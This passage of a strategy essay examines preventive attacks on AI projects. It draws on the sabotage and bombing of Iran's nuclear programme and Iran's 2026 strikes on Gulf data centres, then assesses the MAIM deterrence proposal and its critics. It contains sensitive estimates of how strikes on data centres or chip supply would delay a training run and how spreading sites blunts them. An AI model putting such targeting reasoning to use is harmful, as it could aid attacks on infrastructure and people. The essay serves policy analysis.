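The fate of the uranium remained unknown after the second campaign. In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections would take place, according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). In September the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, regretted that the IAEA had not managed to carry out any inspections in Iran during the latest reporting period. By 19 November inspectors had returned only to Bushehr, and the uranium enriched to 60% was still unaccounted for, according to Murphy's *West presses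 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

People outside Iran also know little about the enrichment plant that inspectors were to visit on the day Israel attacked. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan. In March, Grossi thought that much of the uranium enriched to 60% was there too.

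Iran's terms have also hardened. In 2015 it shipped out nearly all of its enriched uranium. In November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would not give up "a single atom" of its current stock, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

### How limited attacks led to harsher ones

The best example of the process is the mountain site that Iran announced after the July 2020 explosion, which outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain. Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into its tunnels in the autumn of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction there in 2026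 than in any earlier year. American officials think Iran plans to shelter its nuclear programme inside the mountain, according to Israel National News' *Iran plans to use Pickaxe Mountain as shelter for nuclear program* (2026).

Neither the United States nor Israel had bombed Pickaxe Mountain by July. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, gives three obstacles: they would need proof of nuclear activity inside, the United States would have to replenish its stock of penetrating bombs, and the planning would have to be accurate to within metres. The site replaces a workshop that stood in the open and was blown up in 2020, and it may be beyond the reach of the largest conventional bomb in the world.

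The formula used earlier to compare sabotage with a strike shows why hardening can push an attacker towards force. In that example, sabotage was the best choice whenever the attacker put *d*, the chance of subjugation, between 0.1 and 0.6. Now suppose the target learns from the first sabotage, so that a second attempt has only a 0.05 chance of working instead of 0.2. If the other numbers stay the same, the gains are

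sabotage: 5*d* − 2

strike: 50*d* − 20.

The payoffs from sabotage and an air strike are both zero when *d* is 0.4. Below that, neither is worth doing, and above it the strike is always better. Sabotage is no longer the best choice at any value of *d*, so a government that would previously have chosen it must either do nothing or launch an air strike.

But the target may also dig deep enough to protect itself from bombs. If that halves the strike's chance of success to 0.25, a strike is not worthwhile until *d* exceeds 0.8, and a government that put *d* at 0.5 would return to whatever weak sabotage it could still carry out. Iran ended up between these two cases. Fordow was too deep for Israel's bombs but not for America's, so Iran's precautions made Israel depend on a stronger ally. An excluded state facing a buried AI project might have no such ally.

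Attacks on its nuclear programme only partly explain why Iran fortified its sites and enlarged its uranium stockpile. Iran put the main halls at Natanz underground from the beginning, with Osirak in mind, and was digging at Fordow before Stuxnet damaged any centrifuges. The growth in its stockpile after 2019 also owes more to the collapse of the 2015 agreement than to attacks. Force was never the only choice left, since negotiators had another meeting planned both times the bombing started. But the earlier attacks had made negotiation less attractive by greatly reducing inspectors' access and giving Iran reason to think that talks would not protect it.

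### Whether the attacks kept Iran from a bomb

Defenders of the campaign can point out that Iran, which began secret nuclear work in the 1980s and had mastered enrichment by about 2007, still has no known nuclear weapon. North Korea, which the United States considered bombing in 1994 but did not attack, tested a bomb in 2006. On this view, each attack only had to delay Iran's programme until the next one. Stuxnet and the killings gave sanctions time to work, the sanctions brought Iran to the 2015 agreement, and the bombing in 2025 wrecked every enrichment plant then known to be operating. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment.

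Iran enriched uranium every day until June 2025. It has apparently enriched little or none since, however many centrifuges it has hidden, and no earlier act of sabotage had a comparable effect.

The claim about the whole period is weaker, because Iran may not have been trying to finish a bomb. If the American agencies were right, Khamenei preferred to stay close to having one without building it. He had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The threat of attack may have helped deter him from building a bomb, or it may have had little to do with his decision. His son and successor, Mojtaba, has seen Iran attacked even though it stopped short of a bomb. It is unknown whether he will keep to his father's policy, and the inspectors who might have noticed a change are no longer there.

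The attacks probably delayed Iran's programme by years, but they required increasingly drastic action and left outsiders knowing less about what remained. The delay was useful because Iran's enemies already had nuclear weapons, so they were not racing it to build them and could wait. The United States and Israel took almost twenty years to go from secret sabotage to open war. A state trying to delay a guardian would have much less time. If an AI project might be decisive within a year or two, a rival could not try each mild measure in turn and wait to see whether it had worked.

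Bombs destroyed Iran's large, fixed plants but missed the enriched uranium, which was easier to carry away. Copies of a trained model could similarly survive an attack on data centres.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, have compared AI to Iran's nuclear programme. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and one of the proposal's three authors, said in an interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* that whether Iran gets the bomb "depends on what we do and how we strategize", and spoke of AI in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal's claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Iran's history supports the idea that frightened states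 will attack, even during negotiations. It gives less support to deterrence, because the attacks did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium. For most of the campaign the attackers denied what they were doing, and they never publicly agreed on how much enrichment they would tolerate. Israel wanted none, while the 2015 agreement had allowed some.

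## Data centres as military targets

Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026 included attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these as the first known deliberate military attacks on such sites. They show how much damage a data centre can take and how its owners respond, but less about whether a state would start a war to destroy one.

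### What Iran hit

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, though according to an article from Georgia Tech, it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that building. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

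Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to back one another up. The region in the Emirates has three, and the drones disabled two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they guard against a fire or power cut at one site. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payment services failed. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the physical damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive. It also records a strike on 11 March on a data centre in Tehran linked to an Iranian bank.

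Around the beginning of April, Iran hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, and an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran also declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets, among them Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to a June article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College for the Modern War Institute. Within days Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and several other companies.

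In July, Iran said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power station. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) notes that Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so there was little service left to interrupt. OODA Loop reports that satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg show damage at two Amazon sites there, but not the extent of it.

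The outages lasted far longer than the fires. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and that Amazon gave no date for repairs. But most customers were working again by then because they had restored backups, or copied the data they could still reach, to Amazon's data centres in other countries.

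Stargate UAE was to be part of a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the war had forced the Emirates to reconsider the plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan, which replaces the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The government is considering putting some of the network underground.

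OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of the campus, but in mid-September it still had not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the only reason, but Iran helped upset the plans for one of the largest AI projects outside the United States without, as far as outsiders know, hitting it.

### How far the Gulf resembles an AI race

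Iran said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. It was already under heavy bombardment, and it wanted to punish the United States and the countries that hosted American forces, not to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. An excluded state considering a preventive attack would still be at peace, and would have much more to lose by starting a war.

The attacks are better evidence of what a weak state can do. Iran kept two cloud regions out of normal service for months, although the Emirates own American Patriot and THAAD missile defences. But Iran was firing only across the Gulf, at its neighbours. According to the Modern War Institute article, the United States and China will keep most of their data centres at home, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attackers.

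American data centres are not especially well guarded against sabotage. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that earlier drone scares exposed poor planning and weak countermeasures. It also reports that developers had almost 3,000 more data centres planned or under construction in late 2025. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the industry still lacks the federal designation as critical infrastructure that would bring it coordinated government help.

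A coalition might also put some of its computers in member countries, either to share control or because power is cheaper there. That would expose them to more attackers, but an attack would also do the attacker more political harm. Just Security notes that Iran's strikes took place in an armed conflict with the Emirates and Bahrain as well as the United States. A state that bombed a guardian project's sites in five countries would make enemies of all five.

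### Why the largest sites are hard to hide

The world has more than ten thousand data centres, but most store files and run websites. Training a leading AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working on the same calculation. They constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they sit close together. A cluster of 100,000 such chips draws about 150 megawatts, compared with around 20 for a sizeable traditional data centre.

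In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI expected five American sites, built for Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, to reach about a gigawatt each during 2026. The Modern War Institute article lists much larger ones that developers have announced, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site covering 20 square miles of Montana, and a campus of more than 60 square miles in Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9-gigawatt power station. Some of these may never reach their advertised size.

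Nobody can hide a gigawatt data centre. Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the site must get rid of nearly a gigawatt of heat day and night. The cooling equipment fills roofs and yards, and the power lines, substations and gas turbines are just as visible. Epoch AI, a civilian research group, uses commercial satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can use, and a foreign intelligence service can do the same.

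Iran's nuclear facilities were much easier to bury than a large AI data centre would be. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year needs well under a megawatt, so it fits inside a mountain and gives off little heat. A gigawatt AI site uses over a thousand times as much power. The Emirates may still find it worthwhile to bury the halls that hold the chips, since the chips account for more than half the cost of such a site. But much of the cooling and power equipment would have to stay near the surface, and the chips cannot run without it. Burial would therefore do more to save the chips than to prevent an attack from delaying the project.

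A photograph can show that a site uses a gigawatt of power, but not whether its chips are training a guardian or answering customers' questions. An excluded state might therefore know where every large data centre in the coalition is without knowing which one to worry about.

### Why a strike might not stop the project

The large American sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025 held only about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The rest was spread over many smaller sites, where a project that lost its main site could try to continue.

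Companies already train models in more than one place. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft designed a site in Atlanta to work with another in Wisconsin as a single machine. The difficulty is keeping the sites' copies of the model synchronised. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each site might have to send about two terabytes of corrections at every training step. A link carrying ten terabits a second could send them in under two seconds, which is tolerable if each step takes much longer. In 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over about two dozen sites and thought it feasible.

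Spreading a training run across many sites greatly reduces the delay an attacker can cause by destroying one of them. Suppose a run has *T* months left and uses *n* equal sites. If one is destroyed and never replaced, the others need *T* × *n*/(*n* − 1) months to finish, a delay of *T*/(*n* − 1). With six months left, the delay is six months if there are two sites and about twenty days if there are ten. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to hit several sites at once, and a larger attack is harder to deny and more likely to start a war.

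Backing up the model takes little space: about two terabytes for its parameters, or weights, and perhaps ten to fifteen for the full record needed to resume an unfinished training run. If the project regularly sends a copy to another site, a strike costs it only the work done since the last copy. Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned the same lesson, since those with copies elsewhere recovered and those whose data existed only in the wrong zone did not. (Each extra copy is also one more for a spy to steal.)

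Even if a guardian's weights were safe, it would need a great many chips to watch the whole world. An attack after training had finished could therefore still stop it from doing its job by destroying enough of them.

The coalition could replace some of the lost computing power by diverting chips that serve customers. AI companies use a large share of their chips to run finished models for the public, and a government that had just been bombed could order them to stop, leaving ordinary businesses with the shortage. If the main training site held a fifth of the coalition's computing power, the other four-fifths would in theory be more than enough to replace it, though the older chips might be slower and the connections between them worse.

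Better methods can also make up for lost chips. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a project that lost half its chips and got no new ones would regain its old effective capacity in about eight months. Recovery may take longer, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. How much this research depends on chips is disputed, and the answer greatly affects estimates of what a strike would achieve.

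These points suggest that bombing one site would delay a well-prepared project by weeks or a few months. A project that kept all its best chips and its only up-to-date copy in one place could lose much more. Commercial pressure favours big campuses, so coalition governments might have to pay companies to spread out before any attack.

### Losing buildings and losing chips

A data centre can be replaced quickly if the chips are available. In 2024 xAI set up 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Most sites take longer, usually because they have to wait for electricity. A chip factory takes longer still. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

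TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips used outside China, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It makes some in Arizona, but most of its advanced factories are still in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has threatened to take by force. An invasion or blockade could stop production even if no factory were hit, because the factories depend on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts.

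Whether it would be worse for an AI project to lose its computers or its supply of new ones depends on how much work remains. Suppose a project needs a fixed amount of computation and its stock of chips would normally double every year. An attacker can either destroy half the chips it has now, leaving future deliveries untouched, or stop all deliveries for three years. The delays would be:

| Time left before the attack | Half the chips destroyed | No new chips for three years |
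|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 3 years | 2 months | 2 years 7 months |

Stopping the chip factories would delay a project with three years to go much more than one with six months to go, because the first would do most of its work on chips that have not been made yet, while the second already has most of the chips it needs. The example leaves out better methods, stockpiles and chips taken from customers, all of which would shorten the delays. It also assumes that production resumes at full speed after three years, but recovery could take longer if the factories were destroyed.

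Cutting off a rival's chip supply would do the most harm if an excluded state did it years in advance, when the evidence that the rival is building a guardian is weakest. By the time the evidence is good, only an attack on the computers themselves would make much difference, and it might delay the project by just a few months.

Of the possible excluded states, China has the most obvious means of stopping Taiwan's chip production. It would also lose less in AI than its rivals would, because American export controls have kept most of the best chips from it since 2022. But its other industries buy enormous numbers of chips from Taiwan, and Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. China would suffer economic damage and risk war with the United States, and it would delay the guardian only if the guardian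 was still years away. Taiwan matters to Beijing for much older reasons than AI, though, so China's leaders might count the delay as one more benefit of a war they were already considering.

Attackers might want to capture computers instead of destroying them. The Modern War Institute article notes that new data centres for AI are being built in southern Taiwan, while most analysts imagine an invasion aimed at Taipei and the major ports. It suggests that seizing those data centres intact could become an objective in its own right. Captured machines would be less useful if Taiwan disabled them first, or if China could not get parts and software to keep them running.

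The United States already withholds chips and the machines that make them from China, and China limits its exports of critical minerals. According to War on the Rocks, China's limits have delayed American data centres and raised their cost. These non-military measures work slowly and can be weakened by smuggling and substitutes, but a state can impose them long before it has proof of what its rival is building, and can lift them if the two sides reach a deal.

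## The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

An attack on a rival's data centres might gain a state only a few months, but a rival that expects such attacks might decide not to start the project at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its proposal on this hope of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have ruined both.

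### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. A state with sole possession of a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the machine or lost it.
2. Those rivals have the means to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They will therefore threaten to disable it.
4. A state that takes the threat seriously will not try for sole possession.

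If the owner keeps control of the AI, it may be able to invent weapons faster than anyone can respond, and perhaps to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the advantage it could have to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. If the owner loses control, the AI may endanger every country, including the one that built it.

Together, these dangers make disaster more likely than either would alone. Suppose a rival sees a 0.2 chance that the builders lose control and, if they keep control, a 0.5 chance that they use the machine to dominate others. The total chance of disaster is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. It would be 0.5 if the builders were certain to keep control. In the earlier comparison of sabotage with air strikes, sabotage was the better choice at 0.5, but a strike was just as good at 0.6.

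Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power bear on this first step. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and that the defender could use decoys, vary its routines at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. However, Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. MAIM therefore depends on governments fearing a rival's superintelligence, whether or not that fear is correct.

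Rivals could certainly damage a project, but the evidence about data centres does not support the claim that they can disable one. A well-prepared project might recover within months.

It is easier to believe that they would threaten to try. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicted that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would "stand idly by" if an American monopoly were imminent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, so they could arise without any government adopting MAIM as a policy. The situation would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

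MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, though critics have found it hard to tell which is intended. The paper predicts that frightened states will turn to sabotage, and it recommends steps to make this less dangerous. An appendix denies that it is a call to attack anyone. The prediction could be right even if the recommended steps failed, in which case there would be sabotage but little deterrence.

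### From spying to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly hostile options for an excluded state, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to bombing data centres. The top rung, above bombing, is to threaten things unrelated to AI or start a wider war. They present bombing as a last resort and think it will probably be unnecessary.

Starting with mild measures gives the builder a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether anything stronger is needed. But it takes time. Iran's enemies spent almost twenty years moving from sabotage to war. If a state needs two months to carry out each step, judge the result and decide what to do next, it could complete three steps against a project six months from success, but none against one three weeks away.

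The top of the ladder also works differently from the rest. Sabotaging a project is deterrence by denial, where the builder expects the attempt to fail, while attacking the builder's ports or cities is deterrence by punishment, where the builder expects that even if it succeeds, the harm would outweigh the benefits. David Abecassis makes this distinction in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence. He notes that strategists generally consider denial the safer kind.

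### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A threat needs a red line, an act that will trigger it. The proposal's main red line is intelligence recursion, in which AIs do all the AI research and each generation designs the next. AI that only helps human researchers does not cross it. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster overall, the builders could do a decade's work in a year.

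"Superintelligence Strategy" focuses on recursion partly because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one country starts a recursion when its rival is six months behind, and its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has done another five years' worth of research. Recursion also makes an accident more likely, because people would barely supervise the work.

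### Measures to make the threat safer

States could practise a crude form of MAIM without a treaty, by spying on each other and keeping the means of sabotage ready. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals also discuss the escalation ladder beforehand, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. Remote sites would make the threat more believable, since a government might bomb one when it would not bomb a suburb, but they would also make bombing more tempting.

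Under the paper's proposal, rivals should also avoid fortifying their data centres. The paper compares this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to the other's retaliation. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. If a party to a similar agreement on AI gave the same notice, it might be well into a recursion before the six months ended.

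The other measures concern information. Inspectors, perhaps using AI tools, would check whether a data centre was running a recursion or serving ordinary customers. Verifying where chips are would make it harder to equip a secret site. In the most cooperative version, rivals would share control of off-switches for the largest projects.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM borrows its name from nuclear deterrence but works differently:

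| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When the threatening state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means of sabotage |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| What happens if it waits too long | It can still retaliate | It may lose the ability to act |

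The last row matters most. A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack and hit back, known as second-strike capability, does not have to act on an uncertain warning. Waiting prevents a catastrophe if the alarm is false, and the country can still retaliate if it is real. But under MAIM, a government that waits for better evidence may find that the rival's AI can already protect itself. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

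The MAIM threat is in one respect easier to believe than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotaging an unfinished AI project may still keep the rival from succeeding. Nuclear retaliation saves nobody once a country has been destroyed, and strategists long wondered whether a leader would order it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence and liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, which has itself worked under imperfect conditions. They want MAIM only to keep states from a destabilising race for some years, until those states can set up something easier to verify. This modest aim weakens several of the objections, but it does little to reassure a state that expects a decisive project to succeed within those years.

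### Whether a rival could see the moment coming

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could follow the other's progress closely enough. Each could see the other's chips and data centres but not its improvements in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less computing than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. Each country would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and progress may come in sudden bursts. The spying would cause trouble too, because an agent who can tell how far a project has got can often steal its secrets.

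Arnold fears that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to do so.

How much a warning is worth depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. An intelligence agency detects 90% of real recursions, but in years without one it still raises the alarm 10% of the time. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

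0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About two alarms in three are therefore false. If a real recursion would certainly lead to subjugation, *d* in the earlier formula is 0.32, which is high enough to justify sabotage but too low to justify an air strike. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm would be correct about 83% of the time, and a strike would become the best choice. Better information would prevent many mistaken attacks, but it would also make states more likely to attack a rival that really had crossed the line.

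Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They are right that frightened governments could misread each other even if MAIM had never been proposed, but this does not fully answer Arnold. The quality of warnings matters more when governments have a policy of acting on them, and the inspections that would improve those warnings do not yet exist.

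The threat of sabotage is supposed to help bring about inspections by giving states leverage to demand access. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs the threat to get inspections. In principle, a state could break the circle by starting with a crude threat based on spying, winning a little access, and then making the threat more precise. But Iran's case is discouraging, because inspectors lost some access after the sabotage of 2020 and 2021 and far more after the bombing. Arnold's objection stands until rivals agree on inspections, which they would have to do before the first attack.

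### A late red line

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing the red line. The threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and it must have both the ability and the will to act. The threatened harm must exceed the likely gain, and the other side must weigh the two when it decides. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, beginning with the red line itself.

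A government that waits for AIs to take over AI research before it responds is waiting until almost the last possible moment, because recursive improvement might then move too fast for anyone to respond. Setting an earlier threshold is hard because AI tends to improve at many things together. A company that trains a better programming model for its customers also gets a better AI researcher, and it can often improve the model further after training in ways it did not foresee. Abecassis also expects what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response.

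Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If it turns out to be faster, inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

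The comparison with the power grid is not very close, because a blackout is obvious even if nobody defined one beforehand. A laboratory could raise the share of its research done by AIs from 70% to 80% to 90% and look much the same from outside. It could also keep a few people to approve each step and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. Since Abecassis wrote, AI has taken over most of the programming at leading laboratories and a growing part of their research, and no government has publicly named a point at which it would respond.

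Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the general theory of deterrence. She thinks states can more easily deter particular military uses of AI than its development, because there is no reliable sign that a rival is reaching the tipping point. She allows that threats to power supplies, data centres and chips might influence a rival's decisions.

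The critics have the better case here. Rivals should fear recursion, but it is a poor trigger for force unless inspectors are already inside the laboratories. Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor that far better, but states would have to give up many of the benefits of AI to stay below the threshold.

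### A penalty that may be too small

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observed that a state that defies the threat risks having its project wrecked, which is nearly the same outcome as giving the project up, so it may as well defy the threat. Abecassis adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In the strategy exercises he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other and both continued their projects more slowly.

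Let *G* be what the builder gains if the project succeeds, *s* the chance that its rivals stop it, *C* the cost of the project, and *F* any further harm the attacks bring, such as a risk of war. The builder will press on if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *C* + *F*.

Suppose *G* is 100 and *C* is 5. If *F* is zero, the builder risks only its project, and its rivals need a better than 95% chance of stopping the project to deter the builder. Now suppose that a war would mean a loss of 100 for the builder, and that the earlier figures for sabotage and strikes apply. A single act of sabotage has a 0.2 chance of success and a 0.02 risk of war, so the builder compares 80 with 7. A single air strike has a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.2 risk of war, so the builder compares 50 with 25. It carries on in both cases.

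The result changes if the builder believes a second strike will follow a failed one. The builder's chance of success falls to 0.25 and the risk of war rises to 0.28. It now compares 25 with 33 and gives up. With sabotage alone, the rival would have to be ready for ten attempts to deter the builder, even if the builder learned nothing from the earlier ones. In this example, the threat of strikes deters the builder because strikes may lead to war, the outcome MAIM's supporters most want to avoid.

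Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede the objection, but argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to press on. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Tying the threat to recursion might push it towards less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions before they considered drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any government would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences when faced with such a response.

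This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but as a defence of deterrence it depends on the last point, about how determined governments will be. The proposal's own premises make that point hard to believe. If the winner gains overwhelming power and the loser may not survive, both sides have strong reasons to take risks. Fear of losing control might hold them back more than fear of sabotage. Builders who expect a one-in-three chance that a recursion would ruin their own country may hesitate even without a threat from abroad.

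### Sabotage that fails or that nobody claims

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear warhead is almost certain to destroy its target, but nobody knows whether sabotage would stop an AI project. Radar and satellites can show where a missile came from, but a country may never learn who sabotaged its software. A state considering sabotage also has to weigh the victim's response. The American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

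Hendrycks and Khoja say that it doesn't matter whether the saboteur can be identified. Nuclear deterrence requires the victim to know whom to retaliate against, but anonymous sabotage can still stop a project, and the expectation of it can discourage a builder.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that denial can deter a state that does not know who would sabotage its project. But they also want the early steps on the escalation ladder to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a warning is of little use if the rival cannot tell who sent it. The rival may not even recognise it as a warning, since the operators at Natanz could not tell whether sabotage or bad parts had broken their centrifuges. If only two great powers were involved, each could usually guess that the other was responsible. If several states were left out of a project, a warning from one might bring retaliation against another.

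The objection about retaliation is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat to respond to cyberattacks with nuclear force as evidence that vague red lines can work. But if that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter sabotage of American data centres. A supporter of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's post, agreed that a state could threaten all-out retaliation for any attack on its AI. The commenter called this effective hardening and thought it plausible but destabilising. Both states would then have made threats over the same project, each counting on the other to back down.

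Only a builder with nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally could protect its project in this way. A coalition of rich states almost certainly could, so the projects outsiders feared most would also be the most dangerous to attack.

### A threat of war on uncertain evidence

Rehman and colleagues described the threat as unilateral and coercive, and doubted that it would be credible. They argued that neither the United States nor China could tell when to attack, and that neither could hit enough of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons. If a state believed it could finish before its rival acted, the threat would give it a reason to hurry. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and they warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

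Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance begins the coercion, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect public opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They attribute the hair trigger to superintelligence and argue that MAIM would make it safer by replacing improvised attacks with steps that both sides understood beforehand.

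Whether sabotage is legitimate self-defence depends on how certain the danger is. The self-defence argument was also used to justify the invasion of Iraq. Excluded states would very probably find it convincing, but the builders would not, and whether they retaliate depends on what they think.

The reply to the hair-trigger objection is stronger. States can already fear a rival's AI, prepare to sabotage it and misread its progress, so critics have to show that MAIM would make this worse. It could do so by leading governments to expect attacks and prepare their own, or it could improve matters by leading them to discuss limits first. *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics both rely mainly on reasoning about these effects, because no two states have tried MAIM.

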